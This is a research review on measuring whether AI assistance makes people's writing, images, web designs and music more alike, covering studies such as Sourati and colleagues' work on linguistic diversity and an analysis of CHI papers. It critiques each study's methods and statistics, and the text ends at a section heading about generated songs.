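Experiments show how AI assistance can affect the writing of a few hundred people over an hour or so. Researchers studying convergence in published writing usually know when an AI system became available but not who used it, because authors rarely say how they wrote their texts.

### Stories, local news and research abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, a study since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, analyzed three collections of texts, all starting in January 2018:

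- 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where users respond to writing prompts
- 379,583 articles from Patch, which publishes local news across the United States
- 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work

The researchers measured five features of each text's complexity. One was the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject. The other four described vocabulary: the type-token ratio, the number of words that appear only once, and two measures of how evenly a text draws on its vocabulary. They calculated the variance of each feature across all the texts from a given month, then averaged the five variances. A fall in this average means texts became more alike in complexity, whether they were getting simpler or more complex.

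They then fitted a line to the monthly figures, allowing the line to jump when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and to change slope afterwards. In the table, the slope after the release is the earlier slope plus the estimated change.

| Texts | Slope before | Immediate change | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0022 |
| Reddit | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0023 |
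| Patch | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0019 |

The change in slope was statistically significant for all three collections, though only just for Patch (p = 0.049).

Variance on arXiv was already falling before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't have started the decline. It may have sped the decline up, but a decline that was already accelerating would produce the same result. The immediate drop on Patch is puzzling because people took up ChatGPT gradually. It might instead reflect a change in what Patch published.

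To connect the decline to AI use, Sourati and colleagues used a detector called Binoculars to estimate the monthly share of AI-written texts. They then ran a Granger causality test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past allows. Past AI use helped predict variance on arXiv (p = 0.036) and Reddit (p = 0.002), but not on Patch (p = 0.114). A nonlinear version of the test gave the same pattern.

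These tests are weaker than their name suggests. Something else could have affected AI use first and variance later, and a significant result doesn't by itself show whether variance went up or down. The Reddit test also used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating 41 coefficients from 62 months of data.

The Patch test had even less data, so its failure to detect an effect is poor evidence that AI had none there. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have preserved the variety in Patch's writing, but they chose Patch partly because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do.

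Text length could also explain all three declines. The type-token ratio and the number of words that appear only once both depend on length, so their variance could fall if people started writing texts of more similar lengths.

### Rewriting older texts with AI

Sourati and colleagues also tested directly whether AI editing reduces variance. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT's release and had three language models rewrite them in response to ordinary requests, such as to rephrase a text or improve its grammar. They then used Levene's test to compare the variance of complexity before and after rewriting.

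The table shows the approximate change in variance for two of the twelve instructions.

| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro | Improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 | Improve grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

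Sourati and colleagues report significant reductions of 21 to 50 percent, although their table includes one of 18 percent. The exception is Llama 3, which made abstracts less alike when asked to improve their grammar. This increase in variation was not quite significant under Levene's test (p = 0.066), but a bootstrap interval for the change excluded zero.

The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. Embeddings of the original and rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87 percent of cases. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity of meaning, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3. But the style could change a great deal. In one story, a prisoner tied to a chair could still twist from side to side. When asked for a more academic style, GPT-3.5 wrote that "limited torsional mobility of the torso remained."

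### Why a model's rewrite is not what an author publishes

The rewriting study shows how three models revise human drafts when no person reviews the changes. Writers who use AI choose which passages to rewrite, compare several versions and undo changes they dislike. They also use different models and instructions, and many other writers use no AI at all.

Stylistic convergence can persist even when authors reject some of the AI's changes. Baumler and colleagues' participants edited AI drafts to sound like themselves, and their texts were still more alike in style than those they wrote alone. But the size of the effect in Sourati and colleagues' experiment is not an estimate of its size when authors have the final say.

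Partial adoption causes a further complication. Suppose a share *p* of published texts are AI-assisted, and their average complexity differs from that of other texts by *d*. The variance of the whole collection is then:

*p* × (variance with AI) + (1 − *p*) × (variance without AI) + *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*²

Suppose the variance in complexity is 0.0090 without AI and 0.0070 with it, and a fifth of texts are AI-assisted. The weighted average of the two variances is 0.0086. If AI also raises average complexity by 0.05, the difference between the two groups' averages adds 0.0004, which brings the total back to 0.0090. The AI-assisted texts are more alike, but the published collection is as varied as before because it now contains two kinds of text. Convergence can therefore be missed when variance is measured across a whole website, until most people use AI.

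### Losing clues about the author

Writing style gives clues to an author's traits, such as age or political party. Sourati and colleagues tested whether AI rewriting removes these clues, using speeches from the US Congress, student essays, Facebook posts and responses to news articles. They trained programs to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied the same programs to AI rewrites.

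The table gives the programs' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above chance disappeared.

| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Chance | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
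| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The programs' mistakes were also skewed. After the texts were rewritten, the programs more often classified authors as older, male and Democratic, and as having lower empathy and stronger moral concerns.

Some of the lost accuracy might be recoverable. The programs were trained only on original texts, so they might have failed because the rewritten texts differed from their training data, even if some clues remained. Training new programs on rewritten texts would show how much information the AI had removed.

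Sourati and colleagues also checked some of the verbal clues that psychologists use. In the original speeches, men used fewer negative emotion words than women, by 0.25 standard deviations. After rewriting, the gap was 0.09 and no longer significant. But the link between neuroticism and negative emotion words was about as strong as before, with a correlation of 0.190 in the originals and 0.199 in the rewrites.

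Some of the links that the researchers count as lost barely changed. The correlation between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060, enough to lose statistical significance, but a drop that small is weak evidence that AI erased the link.

There is better evidence that clues about the writer weaken even when people control the final text. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people wrote their own essays and chose which AI suggestions to accept. A program was consistently worse at telling Indian writers from American ones when the writers had AI suggestions.

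### Forty-four years of conference papers

*How Did Writing Change At CHI* reaches the opposite conclusion about academic prose. The researchers analyzed the full text of 14,262 papers from every meeting between 1982 and 2026 of CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They treated the 2024 papers as the first whose authors could have used ChatGPT, because they were submitted in September 2023.

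The researchers compared papers from 2024–2026 with those from the previous three years and found that vocabulary within papers had become more varied. A measure of how far a text runs before its words start to repeat rose by 18.9 percent. Variation in sentence length within papers barely changed. They conclude that the prose did not homogenize, which they say contradicts Sourati and colleagues.

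The two findings are compatible because the vocabulary score describes a typical CHI paper, while Sourati and colleagues' variance describes how much texts differ from each other. Sourati and colleagues themselves found that average complexity rose while its variance fell.

Corpus and colleagues found the same combination on Change.org. Access to the AI tool raised vocabulary variety within petitions by 6 percent but made petitions more similar to each other. Short, common verbs such as "stop" and "let" had dominated petition titles, but verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent.

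*Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of AI rewrites of personal stories, describes how this can happen. People tend to repeat favorite words, and the AI replaces the repetitions with a wider range of words that are less particular to the speaker.

The CHI study includes one direct measure of convergence, the share of four-word phrases that appear in at least two papers. For each year, the researchers drew 25 papers at random, kept the first 2,000 words of each, and averaged the results of 60 such draws. The share stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 percent from 2009 to 2020. It was between 0.42 and 0.45 percent in each year from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 0.39 percent in 2026.

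AI probably did not start this rise, because authors submitted the 2021 papers more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The fall in 2026 is also hard to explain if AI makes phrasing more alike, since AI use was probably more common than ever that year. But four-word phrases capture only one kind of similarity. Papers could share sentence structure and tone without sharing many exact phrases.

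The researchers also found errors in two earlier versions of their analysis. One compared fewer papers in recent years, which produced a false decline in shared phrases. The other counted the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers drawn for 2020. Anyone measuring shared phrases should read the most common ones before interpreting the total.

### AI-favored words in the news

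Researchers can find evidence of AI's influence by counting words, without classifying individual texts. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, began by identifying the words that a model overuses. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from news published in 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each to GPT-4.1-mini, and compared the model's ending with the original.

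In English, "emphasize" appeared in 16 of the human endings and 5,180 of the model's. Juzek ranked words by the logarithm of this ratio, adding a half to each count so that words with a count of zero still get a score:

ln(5,180.5 / 16.5) = 5.75

Juzek then tracked the top 20 AI-favored nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1 percent on average, while the frequency of words that the model and people used at equal rates fell by 4.5 percent. The AI-favored words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their frequency rose by 25.5 percent in English and 88.9 percent in Romanian, but fell by 33.2 percent in Persian.

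The size of the increase depends on which words are counted. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average increase was 9.9 percent. The choice of model matters too. GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of English words correlated strongly with GPT-4o's (0.956) but much less with that of Google's Gemini (0.46).

The mix of news sources also changed from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for this because the data didn't identify each sentence's source. The comparison words help, since a general change in the data should affect them too, but they can't rule out a shift towards sources that had always used words like "innovative".

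Wider use of AI-favored words suggests that AI has influenced news writing, but it doesn't measure convergence. If only some journalists start using "emphasize", the difference between them and their colleagues grows. Juzek cites a study of English news by Fitterer and colleagues that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenization.

Lists of AI-favored words also go out of date. In CHI papers, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. A researcher who counted only "delve" might conclude that CHI authors had stopped using AI.

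### How detector errors affect the results

Binoculars flags text that a language model finds unusually predictable. On benchmarks, it identifies over 95 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flags under 1 percent of human ones. Researchers can use such rates to correct an estimate of AI use:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of AI-written stories and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written ones. If it flags 10 percent of all stories, the true share written with AI is (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or about 9.6 percent. But Binoculars has mainly been benchmarked on text written entirely by AI, and Sourati and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested it on mixed writing. If people mostly use AI to edit their drafts, and the detector catches only 40 percent of those texts, the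 same 10 percent flagged would imply a true share of about 23 percent.

An error rate that changes over time could create a false trend in estimated AI use, whereas a constant one would distort only the level. If people started writing more conventionally for reasons unrelated to AI, their texts would become more predictable and the detector would flag more of them. The variance might fall at the same time, which would make it look as though AI use had caused the convergence.

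Changes in who writes could have a similar effect. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* cites research showing that detectors trained on labeled examples tend to wrongly flag writing in less standard varieties of English as AI-generated. If more people who write that way join a website, the estimated AI share could rise even if nobody uses AI.

One check is to run the detector on texts from before ChatGPT. If the share it flags changes much during those years, the change is probably error. Another option is to build a detector for a particular tool, as Corpus and colleagues did for the tool on Change.org. This is easier than detecting AI in general, because every draft came from one model with the same hidden instructions.

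### Other explanations for convergence

Editorial rules can make writing more alike without any AI. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, the same year shared phrases became more common. The researchers ruled out paper length as the reason words got longer, because the increase was about the same in short and long papers, but they couldn't rule out other effects of the new format. Comparing submitted drafts with the published versions would show how much editors and reviewers contribute to the similarity, and comparing conferences that changed their rules in different years would help separate the effects of the rules from those of AI.

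Published writing may also change because different people are writing it. CHI published 637 papers in 2022 and 1,703 in 2026, so many of the recent authors were probably new to the conference. The best way to control for this is to compare the same authors' work before and after AI became available, which the CHI researchers did not do. Corpus and colleagues made this comparison and found that the wording of petitions changed in the same way among people who wrote both with and without access to the tool as it did across the whole website.

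A third possibility is that people pick up AI phrasing by reading it. Juzek suggests that repeated exposure makes AI-favored words seem more familiar and therefore more acceptable. A detector might classify these imitators as AI users.

Unscripted speech can help distinguish people picking up AI's vocabulary from people using AI-written text, because speakers can't paste in text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI* cites a finding by Yakura and colleagues that AI-favored words became more common in spontaneous academic conversation on podcasts. But the rapid fall of "delve" in CHI papers suggests that authors had not adopted it as a lasting habit. The researchers think newer models produce the word less often.

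Records of how people wrote would provide the clearest evidence. With an author's permission, a document's editing history could show whether the author typed a phrase or pasted it. Researchers could then measure convergence separately in the typed and pasted text, as Padmakumar and He did in their experiment.

### Bans and staggered releases

Italy lost access to ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The ban affected the whole country at once, so losing access did not depend on a writer's interest in AI. If ChatGPT was making Italian writing more alike, similarity should have fallen relative to other countries during the ban and risen again afterwards.

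Research on Italy's ChatGPT ban has focused on outcomes other than stylistic convergence. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined the output of software developers, who could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that the ban reduced developers' productivity by 8.7 percent. It also found that Italian searches for "VPN", a tool for getting around such bans, rose sharply during the ban. If many people evaded the ban, the true effect of losing ChatGPT would be larger than the estimate.

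An effect on similarity would be harder to detect, because few people used ChatGPT in early 2023. If a tenth of writers had used it, both texts would have been AI-assisted in only 1 percent of pairs. If those pairs were 0.10 more similar than others, a ban that everyone obeyed would lower average similarity by 0.001. Four weeks of writing would probably be too little to detect this drop.

Some websites banned AI-written answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compared communities on the Stack Exchange network with and without such bans. Before the bans, a detector flagged a similar share of answers as AI-written in both groups. Afterwards, the share was significantly lower in the communities with bans, but not zero. *Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow, a programming site that banned ChatGPT, with Reddit and found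 that the language of answers on Stack Overflow changed.

Researchers could use bans on AI-written answers to study convergence by comparing different people's answers to similar questions. They would have to account for moderators deleting answers they suspect are AI-written, because this could make the remaining answers more varied even if nobody changed how they wrote.

Comparisons during a ban also understate AI's effect if people keep their AI-influenced habits after losing access, and some evidence suggests they do. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), a small study, followed 61 college students through a seven-day experiment in which some used ChatGPT for creative tasks. When those students later worked without it, their creativity scores returned to their earlier level, but their work remained more alike, including 30 days after the experiment.

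The staggered release on Change.org avoids this problem because it began with people who had never had the tool. It remains the strongest evidence of convergence in published writing. Corpus and colleagues also got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India as comparison countries in their main analysis, so something unusual about Australia is unlikely to explain the findings. However, they measured similarity with a general-purpose embedding, so longer petitions and more similar arguments may explain some of the increase.

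## Measuring convergence in images and design

There is good evidence that AI-generated images influence what designers draw, but weaker evidence that they make different people's work more alike. Fewer studies of visual work than of writing have a comparison group that worked without AI, and some groups would converge even without it because their members copy each other.

### How researchers compare visual work

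Image embeddings let researchers compare millions of pictures. Recent studies often use DINO models, which learn from images without captions and so can pick up visual features that a caption would leave out. But like CLIP, they also respond to subject matter.

Human judges are more practical for a few hundred works. They can sort sketches into groups of similar designs, then count how many groups each person's sketches fall into and how many people have sketches in each group.

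Designers also study fixation, the tendency to stick to features of an example one has already seen. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that hears a suggestion for electric buses and then discusses only electric vehicles until someone mentions bicycles. Fixation long predates AI image generators. In classic experiments by Jansson and Smith, people who saw an example solution produced about as many designs as people who didn't, but their designs were more like the example.

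As with anchoring in writing, fixation makes different people's designs converge only if they fixate on similar examples.

### An experiment with chatbot avatars

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues asked 60 people with some experience in visual design to sketch as many avatars as they could in 20 minutes for a kind and intelligent chatbot. Everyone first saw an example, a robot with 14 distinctive features. The researchers then randomly assigned 20 people to work without help, 20 to use Google's image search and 20 to use Midjourney, an AI system that generates images from text.

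Two judges who didn't know the aims of the experiment counted how many of the robot's features appeared in each sketch. Two judges also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 groups. The table shows the estimated probability that each source of images made people's work worse than having no help.

| Measure | Calculation | AI images | Image search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation | Features shared with the example / 14 | Over 99% | 98% |
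| Number of ideas | Sketches per person | 76% | 98% |
| Variety | (Groups a person's sketches fall into − 1) / 82 | 86% | 92% |
| Originality | 1 − (other people with a sketch in the same group / 59) | 97% | 80% |

The clearest result is for fixation. According to the researchers' model, a typical sketch had about 3.3 of the robot's 14 features when people worked without help, 4.6 with image search and 4.9 with AI images. AI images increased fixation only slightly more than image search did, so seeing finished pictures may matter more than whether an AI made them.

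People with AI also had fewer, less varied and less original ideas on average than people without help. The evidence for the differences in number and variety is weak, and people using image search had fewer and less varied ideas than people using AI. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) reverses the comparison with image search, reporting that people had fewer and less varied ideas with AI.

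Originality is the measure closest to convergence, because it compares different people's work. AI had a small effect on it. For a typical sketch by someone without help, about 8 of the other 59 participants had drawn something in the same category, compared with about 10 for a sketch by someone with AI. But the score compares each sketch with those from all three groups of participants, so it doesn't show whether AI users' sketches were more like each other's. The researchers would have had to compare sketches within each group to find that out.

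### Copying the AI's images

The researchers also counted the example robot's features in the AI images that each person had seen just before drawing. Across 82 sketches, the fixation scores of the images and the sketches had a correlation of 0.56, so sketches tended to look more like the example robot when the images did.

This correlation doesn't prove that the images caused the fixation. Someone already thinking about robots would probably ask for pictures of robots and then draw one. Of the participants' 117 prompts, 57 percent contained "robot", "chatbot" or "chatbox", and 44 percent contained a word from the design brief. An experiment could separate the influence of the images from that of people's own ideas by showing them randomly chosen AI images regardless of their prompts.

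Some participants' sketches moved away from the example robot but became fixated on the AI's images instead, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. One participant entered the prompt "goddess", drew a woman's face, and then made three similar sketches that closely resembled Midjourney's images. These sketches had low fixation scores because they shared few features with the robot. Measuring only similarity to the original example would have missed this kind of copying.

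One possible explanation is that AI images look finished. Seven professional designers at a car company told Lin and colleagues that AI-generated designs seemed "too complete", so it was hard to see how to develop them further. Earlier research that Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues cite found that rough or partial examples lead to less fixation than polished ones.

The effect may also depend on who uses the AI. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) reports an experiment in which 50 professional artists and a similar group of laypeople used the same image generator. The artists produced more divergent ideas. But everyone worked with AI, so the experiment can't show whether AI reduces variety less among artists than among laypeople.

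### Artists who adopt image generators

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied over 4 million works by more than 50,000 users of a large art-sharing website. They identified about 5,800 of these users as adopters of AI image generators, based on whether they had tagged their work with terms such as "Midjourney" or posted it in AI art communities. They then compared changes in the adopters' work with changes in the work of artists who hadn't adopted AI.

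The researchers measured content and visual features separately. For content, they used an AI model to caption each picture and compared embeddings of the captions. For visual features, they compared DINO embeddings of the pictures. They defined a work's novelty as its distance from works posted in earlier months.

After artists adopted AI, the average novelty of both their content and their visual features fell relative to non-adopters. The novelty of their most unusual subjects (peak content novelty) rose, though the increase was only marginally significant. Peak visual novelty fell, meaning that even their most visually unusual work became more conventional.

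This is some of the best evidence of stylistic convergence in pictures made with AI. Zhou and Lee suggest that artists may use formulaic prompts to get a consistent look, and that many download AI models customized to produce a particular style.

However, novelty doesn't measure spread. If every artist switched to the same new style at once, their works would be far from earlier ones but very close to each other. The method could also exaggerate the difference between adopters and non-adopters. The researchers added each month's works to the collection they used to judge later ones, and adopters posted many more works than before. As AI-assisted pictures filled the collection, a non-adopter's work could start to seem more novel even if it hadn't changed.

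Artists also chose whether to adopt AI. The researchers checked their results with a second method that more closely matched the earlier trends of adopters and non-adopters, but artists who already planned to change their style may still have been more interested in AI.

Even artists who avoid AI may change their behavior because of it. On November 11, 2022, the art website DeviantArt introduced an image generator and made users' works available for AI training by default. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) estimates that digital artists who didn't use AI then posted 21 percent fewer works, with makers of handmade crafts as the comparison group. If the artists with the most distinctive styles withdrew their work first, the remaining work by non-adopters would become more conventional too, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would understate AI's effect on adopters.

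### Who widens the range of subjects

In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) examined whether AI users were adding to the total range of subjects in art. They followed 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and compared AI adopters with non-adopters who had similar earlier output and prominence on the website.

Zhou and colleagues again used captions to represent subjects, and reduced the embedding of each caption to five numbers. They then found the convex hull of all the works, the smallest shape without dents that encloses every point. In two dimensions, it looks like a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. The researchers counted the works at the corners of the hull, which have the most extreme combinations of subjects, as new contributions.

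Adopters and non-adopters had similar ranges of subjects before image generators arrived, and the release of Midjourney in February 2022 had no immediate effect on the range. The adopters' range began to grow faster after Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that anyone could download and modify, came out in late 2022.

Adopters contributed more new subjects mainly because they made more works. When all their works were counted, they had on average 2.2 percent more works at the corners than non-adopters. The researchers then randomly removed about 48 percent of the adopters' works so that both groups had the same number. After this adjustment, adopters had 2.1 percent fewer works at the corners than non-adopters.

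At first, a few very productive artists accounted for most of the expansion. The top 10 percent of adopters made nearly 35 percent of the corner works before AI, and their share rose after Midjourney's release. By the end of 2023, it had fallen to about 23 percent as more artists contributed, while the top 10 percent of non-adopters still had over 30 percent.

The artists who gained most from making more works had explored a narrow range of subjects before adopting AI. Those who had already explored widely barely increased their output and seem to have kept finding new subjects at about the same rate.

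A wider total range can coexist with convergence. Suppose researchers place ten works on a line according to their subjects:

| Collection | Positions | Total range | Average distance between works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 3.7 |
| With AI | 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 11 | 11 | 2.2 |

The second collection has a wider range because of its two unusual works, but its other eight are identical. It offers more variety to someone looking for the most unusual work, but less to someone browsing at random.

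Zhou and colleagues left out visual style because it depends heavily on which AI model and settings an artist uses. Their findings therefore don't conflict with the earlier evidence that adopters' pictures became less visually novel.

### Remix parties and groups that copy themselves

Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026), in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*, studied Artbreeder, a website where people build directly on each other's pictures. The site holds daily "remix parties" that begin with a single image. Users combine that image or any later entry with other images, often adding a text prompt, and an AI model produces the result.

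The researchers collected 130,882 images from 368 parties between April 2024 and May 2025. They used half the parties to learn which kinds of image were typical of the website, then measured how unusual the images in the other half were. That second half included 65,108 remixes by 780 people.

Novelty rose over the first six to nine hours of a party, then fell by about 0.3 standard deviations. Each remix also tended to change the image less than the one before. The average distance between an image and the images it came from was 0.45 for the first step from the starting image, but 0.30 from the thirteenth step onward. In 85 percent of parties, this distance was smaller in the last third than in the first.

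Smaller changes don't necessarily make a collection more alike, because users can keep moving in different directions. The overall spread of images, a more direct sign of convergence, fell from the third step onward in 73 percent of parties. The share of close-up portraits of women also rose by 3.3 percentage points over a party, while that of landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1 points. These results are mostly evidence about content rather than style, especially since the embeddings came from a version of CLIP.

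The study has no comparison group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the convergence. Youngblood and colleagues cite experiments in which people copied languages, writing systems and songs from each other without AI, and the copies gradually became more stable and alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group also converged when people saw each other's ideas. Artbreeder also told its users to keep some aspect of the original image.

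AI models can also converge without human involvement. *‘Visual elevator music’* (Elgammal, 2026) describes research by Arend Hintze and colleagues in which AI systems repeatedly turned images into captions and captions back into images. The results drifted towards generic scenes. Either human copying or the AI's own tendencies could therefore explain the drift on Artbreeder, and Youngblood and colleagues say they cannot separate the two.

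Overall, users remixed novel images about as often as conventional ones, though they were less likely to remix images with a lot of visual detail. A preference for remixing conventional images therefore probably doesn't explain the fall in novelty. But users could still have made novel images more conventional when they remixed them, through the prompts they wrote or the other images they added.

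The answer would be much better if some parties used AI and others used ordinary image-editing software, with random assignment and the same starting images. If both kinds of party converged, the best estimate of AI's effect would be how much more the AI parties converged.

### Product design

There is little evidence on product design. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) asked ten novice designers to create innovative office chairs with ChatGPT and Midjourney, then compared the 96 designs they submitted with 105 chairs from the Red Dot design contest. They conclude that AI models themselves have a form of design fixation, because the models' training data and structure restrict the designs they produce.

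The contest entries are a poor substitute for a control group. They came from different people working under different conditions, and designers presumably enter their better work in contests. Ten novices working without AI might also have produced chairs more alike than the contest entries. The researchers avoided IKEA's catalog because a single brand's chairs might look too similar, which shows how much the result could depend on the comparison they chose.

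### Web design

The best measurements of AI-assisted web design come from *One Tool, One Taste*, which examined 73 homepages that graduate students made for a course, each for a different real business. The course strongly recommended Lovable, a tool that builds a website from a conversation, and rewarded original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

The average cosine similarity between homepages was 0.23 on DINO embeddings, but the typical homepage had a similarity of 0.49 to its closest match. The two most similar homepages scored 0.86 and belonged to different IT consultancies.

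One analysis sorted 64 of the 73 sites into six visual styles. The most common style, a large banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of a barber and a credit-card rewards app. The number of styles is uncertain, because other reasonable settings gave between three and twelve. The fonts are easier to interpret. Half the sites used Inter for main text, and over half used one of two fonts for headings.

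The researchers also calculated a Vendi score of order 2, which gives more weight to common designs than the standard score does. The designs scored 12.0, compared with an effective number of 21.6 types of business. The researchers describe the designs as much less diverse than the businesses, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the business figure treats any two types as completely different, while the Vendi score accounts for partial similarities.

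A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If every pair of the 73 homepages had a similarity of exactly 0.228, the average before rounding, the score would be:

73² / (73 + 73 × 72 × 0.228²) = 15.4

A collection with no clusters could therefore have a score not far above 12. Estimating how much variety these students lost by using AI would require knowing how similar ordinary small-business websites are on the same measure.

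The students also had the same instructor, lectures and assignment, and some seem to have pasted parts of the assignment into their prompts. A class that built websites by hand would probably have shared some design choices too.

The builders' comments suggest that default designs might survive because builders rarely consider originality. In recordings of nine students at work, only 3.4 percent of 440 spoken judgments about their sites concerned originality, though the exact percentage is uncertain because an AI model did the initial coding. A survey of 58 students also found no detectable link between students' satisfaction with the AI and how unusual their sites were.

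Other work on AI-assisted web design explains why convergence is plausible but does not measure it. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 sources and tries six tools that build websites from descriptions. It notes that a short prompt leaves the AI to choose the layout, colors and much of the content. In one example, AI models produced a minimalist design meant to suit Japanese taste, although Japanese websites are often dense with information. *InfiniteWeb* (2026), which presents a way to generate websites for training AI agents, reports that language models tend to give websites similar visual styles. Its method supplies screenshots of real websites to make the results more varied.

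Websites were already converging before generative AI. *One Tool, One Taste* cites a study by Goree and colleagues of websites from 2003 to 2019, which found that they became more similar after 2007. Goree and colleagues attributed part of the change to shared code libraries and the need for sites to work on mobile phones. Researchers who simply compare websites from before and after AI tools became popular could therefore mistake an older trend for an effect of AI.

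*One Tool, One Taste* proposes comparing its sites with two collections from the same business sectors: older sites by professional designers and sites that people made with template builders. The template sites would be a particularly useful comparison, because many small businesses would use a template if they didn't use AI.

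## Measuring convergence in music

Researchers don't yet know whether AI assistance makes different people's music more alike. Only one randomized experiment seems to have compared people composing with and without AI, and its published results don't cover similarity. Most of the larger studies examine fully generated tracks, in which an AI system produces the whole recording from a person's typed description and perhaps some lyrics. The music in these tracks is AI-only output, even if a person wrote the words.

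### Notes, sounds and words

Two pieces of music can match in one feature and differ in most others:

| Feature | Pieces that match | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Melody | "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" and the alphabet song | Lyrics |
| Harmony (chords) | Two twelve-bar blues songs | Melody, lyrics |
| Rhythm | A tune and a drummer tapping out its rhythm | Pitch, timbre |
| Timbre | Two different pieces for solo piano | Melody, harmony, rhythm |
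| Lyrics | The British and American versions of "O Little Town of Bethlehem" | Melody |

The features researchers can compare depend partly on how they store the music. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) distinguishes between audio and symbolic formats such as MIDI, which lists the notes. A MIDI file makes melodies easy to compare but leaves out most of what makes a singer's voice distinctive. An audio embedding reflects the voice but mixes it with everything else in the recording.

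Even comparing melodies takes some care. C–D–E–C and G–A–B–G have no notes in common, but most people would hear them as the same tune starting at different pitches. Researchers can compare the steps between notes rather than the notes themselves. In semitones, the smallest steps on a piano, both tunes go +2, +2, −4.

### The Carnegie Mellon melody experiment

Jose Oros, Rahul Telang and Richard Randall asked 140 musically trained people to compose a 15-second melody on a small piano keyboard. They gave a randomly chosen group of participants access to Udio, an AI system that generates songs from text, for inspiration. Other people then judged the melodies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *As AI-Generated Music Advances, Humans Still Lead in Creativity, CMU Research Finds*, the melodies by participants with access to Udio were slower, had fewer notes and seemed less creative to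 the judges.

Everyone in this experiment had to play their own melody, so it tested assisted composition. It resembles Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, but AI ideas had the opposite effect on ratings there. One possible reason is that a three-sentence story idea takes seconds to read, while Udio's users had to write prompts and listen to the results, which may have left them less time or attention for composing.

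Carnegie Mellon University doesn't report effect sizes or whether the assisted melodies were more similar to each other. Oros presented the work as a conference poster, and the team doesn't appear to have published a paper yet.

The lower average number of notes doesn't show whether the assisted melodies were more alike. Shorter melodies can differ in fewer ways, so comparing their similarity would require accounting for the number of notes, much as studies of writing need to account for text length.

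### How producers and students use AI

In *AI-Assisted Music Production*, Ronchini, Comanducci and colleagues (2025) observed 17 music producers in one-hour sessions. Each made a track using their usual software and MusicGen, a model that generates music from text. Sixteen said they would use such a tool while looking for ideas. Several changed their plans to suit what the model produced, and one said that it "redefined my project".

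A model could make different producers' music converge by steering them in the same direction, or diverge by giving them unexpected results. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, because all the participants used AI and chose their own genre.

Vague prompts leave more choices to the model. In *MusicScaffold* (2025), a study of adolescents making music with AI, 86.6 percent of prompts were at the two lowest levels of precision. When students disliked a result, only 1.3 percent of their responses were strategic changes, such as asking for a violin. Over 70 percent of the outputs stayed close to the student's first description. This is evidence of similarity within each student's work, but students who began with different descriptions could still have produced very different music.

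### The text behind 100,000 generated songs

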